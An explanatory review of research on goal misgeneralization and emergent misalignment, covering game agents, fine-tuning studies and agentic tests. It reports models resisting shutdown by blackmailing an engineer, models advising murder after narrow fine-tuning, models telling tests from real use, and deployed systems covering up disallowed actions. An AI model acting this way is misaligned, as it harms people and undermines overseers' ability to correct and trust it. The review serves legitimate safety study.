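The coin experiment is in some respects an ordinary case of covariate shift. If the input is a game situation plus an action and the output is the reward, the rule linking them is the same in training and testing, and only the mix of situations changes. The analogy is imperfect because the agent's own actions influence which situations it encounters, and because training selects a way of acting rather than a prediction of reward.

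Shimodaira's correction was for misspecified models, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Misspecification doesn't explain the CoinRun result, because the same kind of network collected the coin much more reliably once training included some levels with the coin in random positions. The network could therefore have learned a much better policy, but without those levels, the training reward didn't favor that policy over running right.

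D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had described this problem for predictive models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data can be used to estimate only that difference.

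For instance, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the model was correctly specified, yet its forecasts depended on the fitting procedure's starting values.

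Large neural networks showed similar ambiguity. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, about 75.9%, but varied more on images chosen to test robustness. The paper attributes this kind of failure to "a lack of positivity", meaning that the training data lack the cases that would distinguish one rule from another. Importance weighting fails for the same reason.

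Suppose that in the coin experiment, 2% of training levels and all test levels have a randomly placed coin. Each training level with a randomly placed coin needs an importance weight of about 1/0.02 = 50, and the others need a weight of about zero, so roughly 2,000 out of 100,000 training levels would count. If no training level has a randomly placed coin, the weight is undefined, as it was when x = 2 was missing from the training data.

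Langosco and colleagues got their improvement without weighting the training levels. Each coin is worth 10 points, so when 2% of coins are elsewhere, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.2 points per level on average. The penalty is small, but going to the coin works in every level, so the agent can learn to do well on the rare levels without doing worse on the common ones. This agrees with Storkey's argument that weighting is unnecessary when the model can represent the right rule and the data are sufficient to identify it.

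The maze experiment shows that the kind of diversity in training matters. When the cheese's position varies only within a small corner region, the agent never sees cheese in most of the maze, including the lower left, however many mazes the developers generate. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels covers the whole range of test positions. The 100,000 training levels already had diverse layouts and enemies, which helped the agent learn to navigate but did not help it learn that the coin was the goal.

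To add the right kind of diversity, developers must anticipate which features that appear together in training might later appear separately. This is easy in CoinRun because the researchers created the ambiguity themselves, but Shah and colleagues doubted that developers could always do it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a training method that emphasizes levels where the agent's performance falls furthest below the best possible.

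### Whether the agents had goals

A skeptic might say that "goal" is just another name for a spurious correlation, because the behavioral definition can also cover image classifiers, such as the medical system that treated a ruler as a sign of a malignant tumor. That system makes one judgment per image, so saying that it pursues the goal of detecting rulers adds little to saying that it relies on them.

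The word "goal" is more informative for the maze agent, which takes many different routes to the same kind of place, so a statement about its destination summarizes many separate actions. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of Langosco's networks for something that corresponds to a destination. During that network's training, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

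Researchers tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes split, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the network pursued different goals in different contexts.

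In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. It changed in only 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse toward the corresponding part of the maze, although some places were hard to steer it to.

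This is good evidence that the network represents the location of the cheese, which was the intended goal, and uses it to choose a route. The evidence about the corner is weaker. Mini and colleagues found a pattern of activity that made the mouse more likely to go to the corner when they added it, but subtracting the pattern did not make the mouse less likely to go there. The experiment also doesn't show that the network plans ahead or compares outcomes.

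In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measurement could settle such questions objectively. One of their objections is that the same behavior can fit goals of different granularity. A mouse that goes to cheese may be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behavior in one maze fits all three. They direct this objection partly at *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which measures how well one can predict a system's behavior by assuming it is optimizing a given goal. Orseau and colleagues had already accepted part of the argument against objectivity in 2018, since their test gives a probability that depends on an observer's assumptions.

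The objection weakens claims to have found an agent's one true goal, but it is less of a problem for using goals to predict behavior. "Move right" and "reach the wall" describe the CoinRun agent equally well in training. They predict different behavior at a permeable wall, however, and the experiment supported "move right".

Whether a system has internally represented goals still matters for what developers should do about a failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines such goals as outcomes that a system consistently chooses its behavior to bring about, by predicting what its actions will lead to. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with a learned model of the world and scores its plans with a learned model of reward. Improving the world model would normally make the system more reliable in new settings, but if the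 reward model is wrong, the same improvement could make the system better at pursuing the wrong goal. The agents in these games had no separate planning component, and Ngo and colleagues regard how much such networks plan implicitly as an open question.

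## Whether behavior outside training predicts misalignment, 2023 to 2026

The game experiments showed that goal misgeneralization can happen. Predicting it in advance, or recognizing it in a system that has misbehaved, involves three separate questions:

- Can researchers predict from a system's training how it will behave outside the training distribution?
- Does a system misbehave more on inputs that are farther from its training data?
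- When a system misbehaves on an unfamiliar test, does the cause lie in its objectives or in a local error?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply answering yes to another. For example, a spam filter may make mistakes that are easy to predict, but it has no objectives that could be misaligned.

### Predicting an agent's choices from its training

Brown and Young studied prediction with agents that see an image of a small maze and earn reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colors and four shapes, and then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which gave 96 more. They put all 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The 276 pairs of objects included a color and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

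Brown and Young tested whether the agents had consistent preferences between objects, which training did not reward. They gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent picks A over B with probability σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should pick A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88%. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent picked more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

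This result predicts some of an agent's choices from its other choices, which is easier than predicting them from its training. But training history also affected preferences in regular ways. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. When both goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, which limited how much they learned to value new features. For instance, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would learn to value the ring shape less than if its first goal had not been red. Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

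Brown and Young built a small model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by a few numbers that determine its preferences and simulates training by adjusting those numbers step by step to increase

J = p + τh(p).

Here p is the probability that the agent reaches its training goal, h(p) is the entropy of that outcome, and τ sets how imperfectly the agent learns. With τ = 0.5, for example, J is highest at p = 0.88 instead of 1. The adjusted numbers then give a prediction for any new pair of objects. The model predicted the agents' preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence that Brown and Young did not use to fit it.

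All the agents used the same type of image-processing network in the same type of maze, with only one agent per training sequence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that agents differing only in their random seed could prefer different objects, so some of the differences between sequences may be due to chance.

### What training can guarantee

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyzes the problem mathematically. Suppose that total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that pursuing a proxy goal lowers the agent's reward by more than C in a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels, but does not lower it in any other level. Because training is imperfect, it may return any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible.

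An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average in training. If α is no greater than ε, training can return this agent, which loses more than βC on average in use. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in use. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to improve the agents greatly.

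The proposed remedy is to minimize regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns in a level and the most any policy could earn there. An adversary chooses the levels where expected regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. In the basic version of the theorem, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of this optimum falls short of the best possible reward by at most ε on any mix of levels, or 0.02 in the example.

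Choosing levels where the agent earns the least reward would not give the same guarantee, because an adversary could pick levels where no policy does well. The proof also assumes that developers can train on the levels that expose the proxy and that the reward is correct on those levels.

In the accompanying experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn grid mazes learned the wrong goal when few mazes distinguished it from the intended one. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones misgeneralized less often. These methods still failed in some cases because a practical adversary does not always find the levels that the theorem assumes it will.

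In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when no training situation distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Suppose an environment is ambiguous in this way and, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first. Then, if a training method can return any agent that performs optimally in training, it may return one that competently pursues the second goal outside training.

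This is compatible with the minimax result, which assumes that the adversary can reach revealing levels. It also doesn't conflict with Brown and Young's predictions, because Friedl and colleagues assume a training method with no preference among equally capable agents. Real networks have inductive biases, which can make their behavior predictable even when the reward doesn't determine it. The theorem doesn't establish how likely misgeneralization is.

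One of their examples shows why developers cannot always add the missing cases. A human engineer labels code samples as correct or incorrect, without making any mistakes, and a system trains on them. The system may learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Adding such code to the training data would not help, because the engineer would label it as correct.

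### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

For language models, much of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

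The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of questions in a test unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. When a user complained about her husband, for example, it suggested hiring someone to kill him. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers used a language model to grade the answers and left out incoherent ones.

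This effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, in models trained to comply with harmful requests, or in models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

Models gave more misaligned answers when questions resembled the fine-tuning data. Asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rate, even in some models that had seemed unaffected. The fine-tuning data were harmful, and behavior got worse closer to them, whereas the usual worry about distributional shift is that behavior gets worse farther from the training data.

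### Measuring distance inside the model

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured closeness using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. They took activations from the model before the harmful fine-tuning and averaged them over all the fine-tuning prompts. A new prompt's distance from the data is then

d(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), ā),

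where a(x) is the new prompt's activations, ā is the average, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

The 822 test prompts came from real chatbot conversations and were selected because a harmful answer was possible. Across 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance and how "evil" the answers were was −0.73, so more distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

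To get these figures, Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared group averages, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. If harm depended linearly on distance plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.73 between averages of 20 would correspond to only about 0.23 for single prompts. The researchers also reported the network layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

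In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how aligned a model's answers to individual questions would be after harmful fine-tuning. They used a regression based on how strongly each question's activations before fine-tuning pointed in each of 150 directions. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. But the regression has to be fitted to the scores of a model that has already gone through the harmful fine-tuning, whereas Li's distance uses those scores only to choose the layer.

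Zhang and colleagues also measured overlap, the share of a test question's activations that lies along the main directions of variation among the training prompts. When overlap was high, fine-tuning changed the activations for the test question in much the same way as it changed those for the training prompts. This fits Li's account of fine-tuning spreading to similar prompts, but it does not show that greater overlap leads to more harmful answers. These activation analyses used only one family of models.

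### Competing explanations

Several researchers attributed emergent misalignment to a general "misalignment direction" in a model's activations that increases misbehavior when added and reduces it when removed. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar directions. Li and colleagues found similar directions only when the datasets had similar formats. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

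The researchers also wrote the same material in two formats, requests for advice and coding tasks, and the coding version produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. They argue that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona, because models prompted to act evil misbehave however far the test questions are from the training data. This is good evidence against a single direction shared by all such models, but a model might still learn a persona that appears only in certain contexts.

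In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that a fine-tuned model's misalignment can depend on the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to answer in the form of a Python string. Another model, trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes, gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one bored on a road trip.

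Later training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not fully remove the effect of coding cues. Even training on insecure code written for teaching, which had seemed safe in the original experiment, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when test questions resembled the training prompts. An ordinary test can easily miss this, because if one prompt in a thousand asked for a Python string, a 22.3% misalignment rate on those prompts would add only about 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

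### Whether emergent misalignment is goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback in training, and the insecure-code experiment does not meet this condition because its training examples were harmful. Betley and colleagues also treat emergent misalignment as a different phenomenon, since the misbehavior is diffuse and does not appear to serve a goal. The model gave harmful advice in a fifth of its answers, which is too inconsistent to count as competently pursuing harm.

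Both phenomena do involve underspecification. "Put security flaws in code" and "harm the user in general" both fit the 6,000 examples, and the fine-tuned model's behavior partly follows the broader rule.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones, so harmful examples may not be necessary to cause it. Fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training, and the researchers suggest this may be part of the explanation. If so, the models would have lost some learned restraint but need not have acquired a new goal.

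### Misbehavior in agents and the reach of safety training

Tests of language models acting as agents give stronger evidence about objectives. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can further its assigned goal by doing something unethical. In one, an agent about to be shut down discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Some models reasoned that the shutdown would prevent them from achieving their goal and decided to blackmail the engineer.

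This behavior is competent and goal-directed, so it fits Carlsmith's description of misaligned behavior better than a wrong prediction does. But the scenario supplied the goal, and the model may have been role-playing. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. On this explanation, misbehavior increases as situations differ more from those covered in safety training.

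To see what would fix the problem, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the agent behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the agent also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
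| A larger set of similar scenarios with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice conversations were much less like the test than the other datasets were, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios similar to the test. They also gave the best overall result on a separate automated assessment of misbehavior. Training on test-like scenarios improved the test score without reducing misalignment on those separate measures, so a model could score well after such training and still be misaligned outside the test.

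The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When preparing the advice data, the researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior on the test was 19%. This supports the researchers' view that learning the reasons for good behavior helps that behavior carry over to new situations. But the advice data also differed from the test-like data in topic and in the model's role, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of learning reasons.

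Diversity helped even when it seemed irrelevant to the task. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety conversations made the agents improve faster on the tests, although they never needed the tools. This resembles the lesson of the maze experiments, except that the developers did not have to reproduce the exact situation in which the model failed.

These results come from two classes of Claude model and a limited set of scenarios. Misbehavior has also occurred outside fiction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

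A model may also notice that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A model's good behavior in a test might depend on cues that it is being tested, which are absent in deployment.

An incident involving a deployed agent can show that the system can behave harmfully outside a laboratory. But outsiders who do not know what it was trained on usually cannot tell whether a correct objective failed to generalize, a flawed reward encouraged the behavior, or the system made a mistake.
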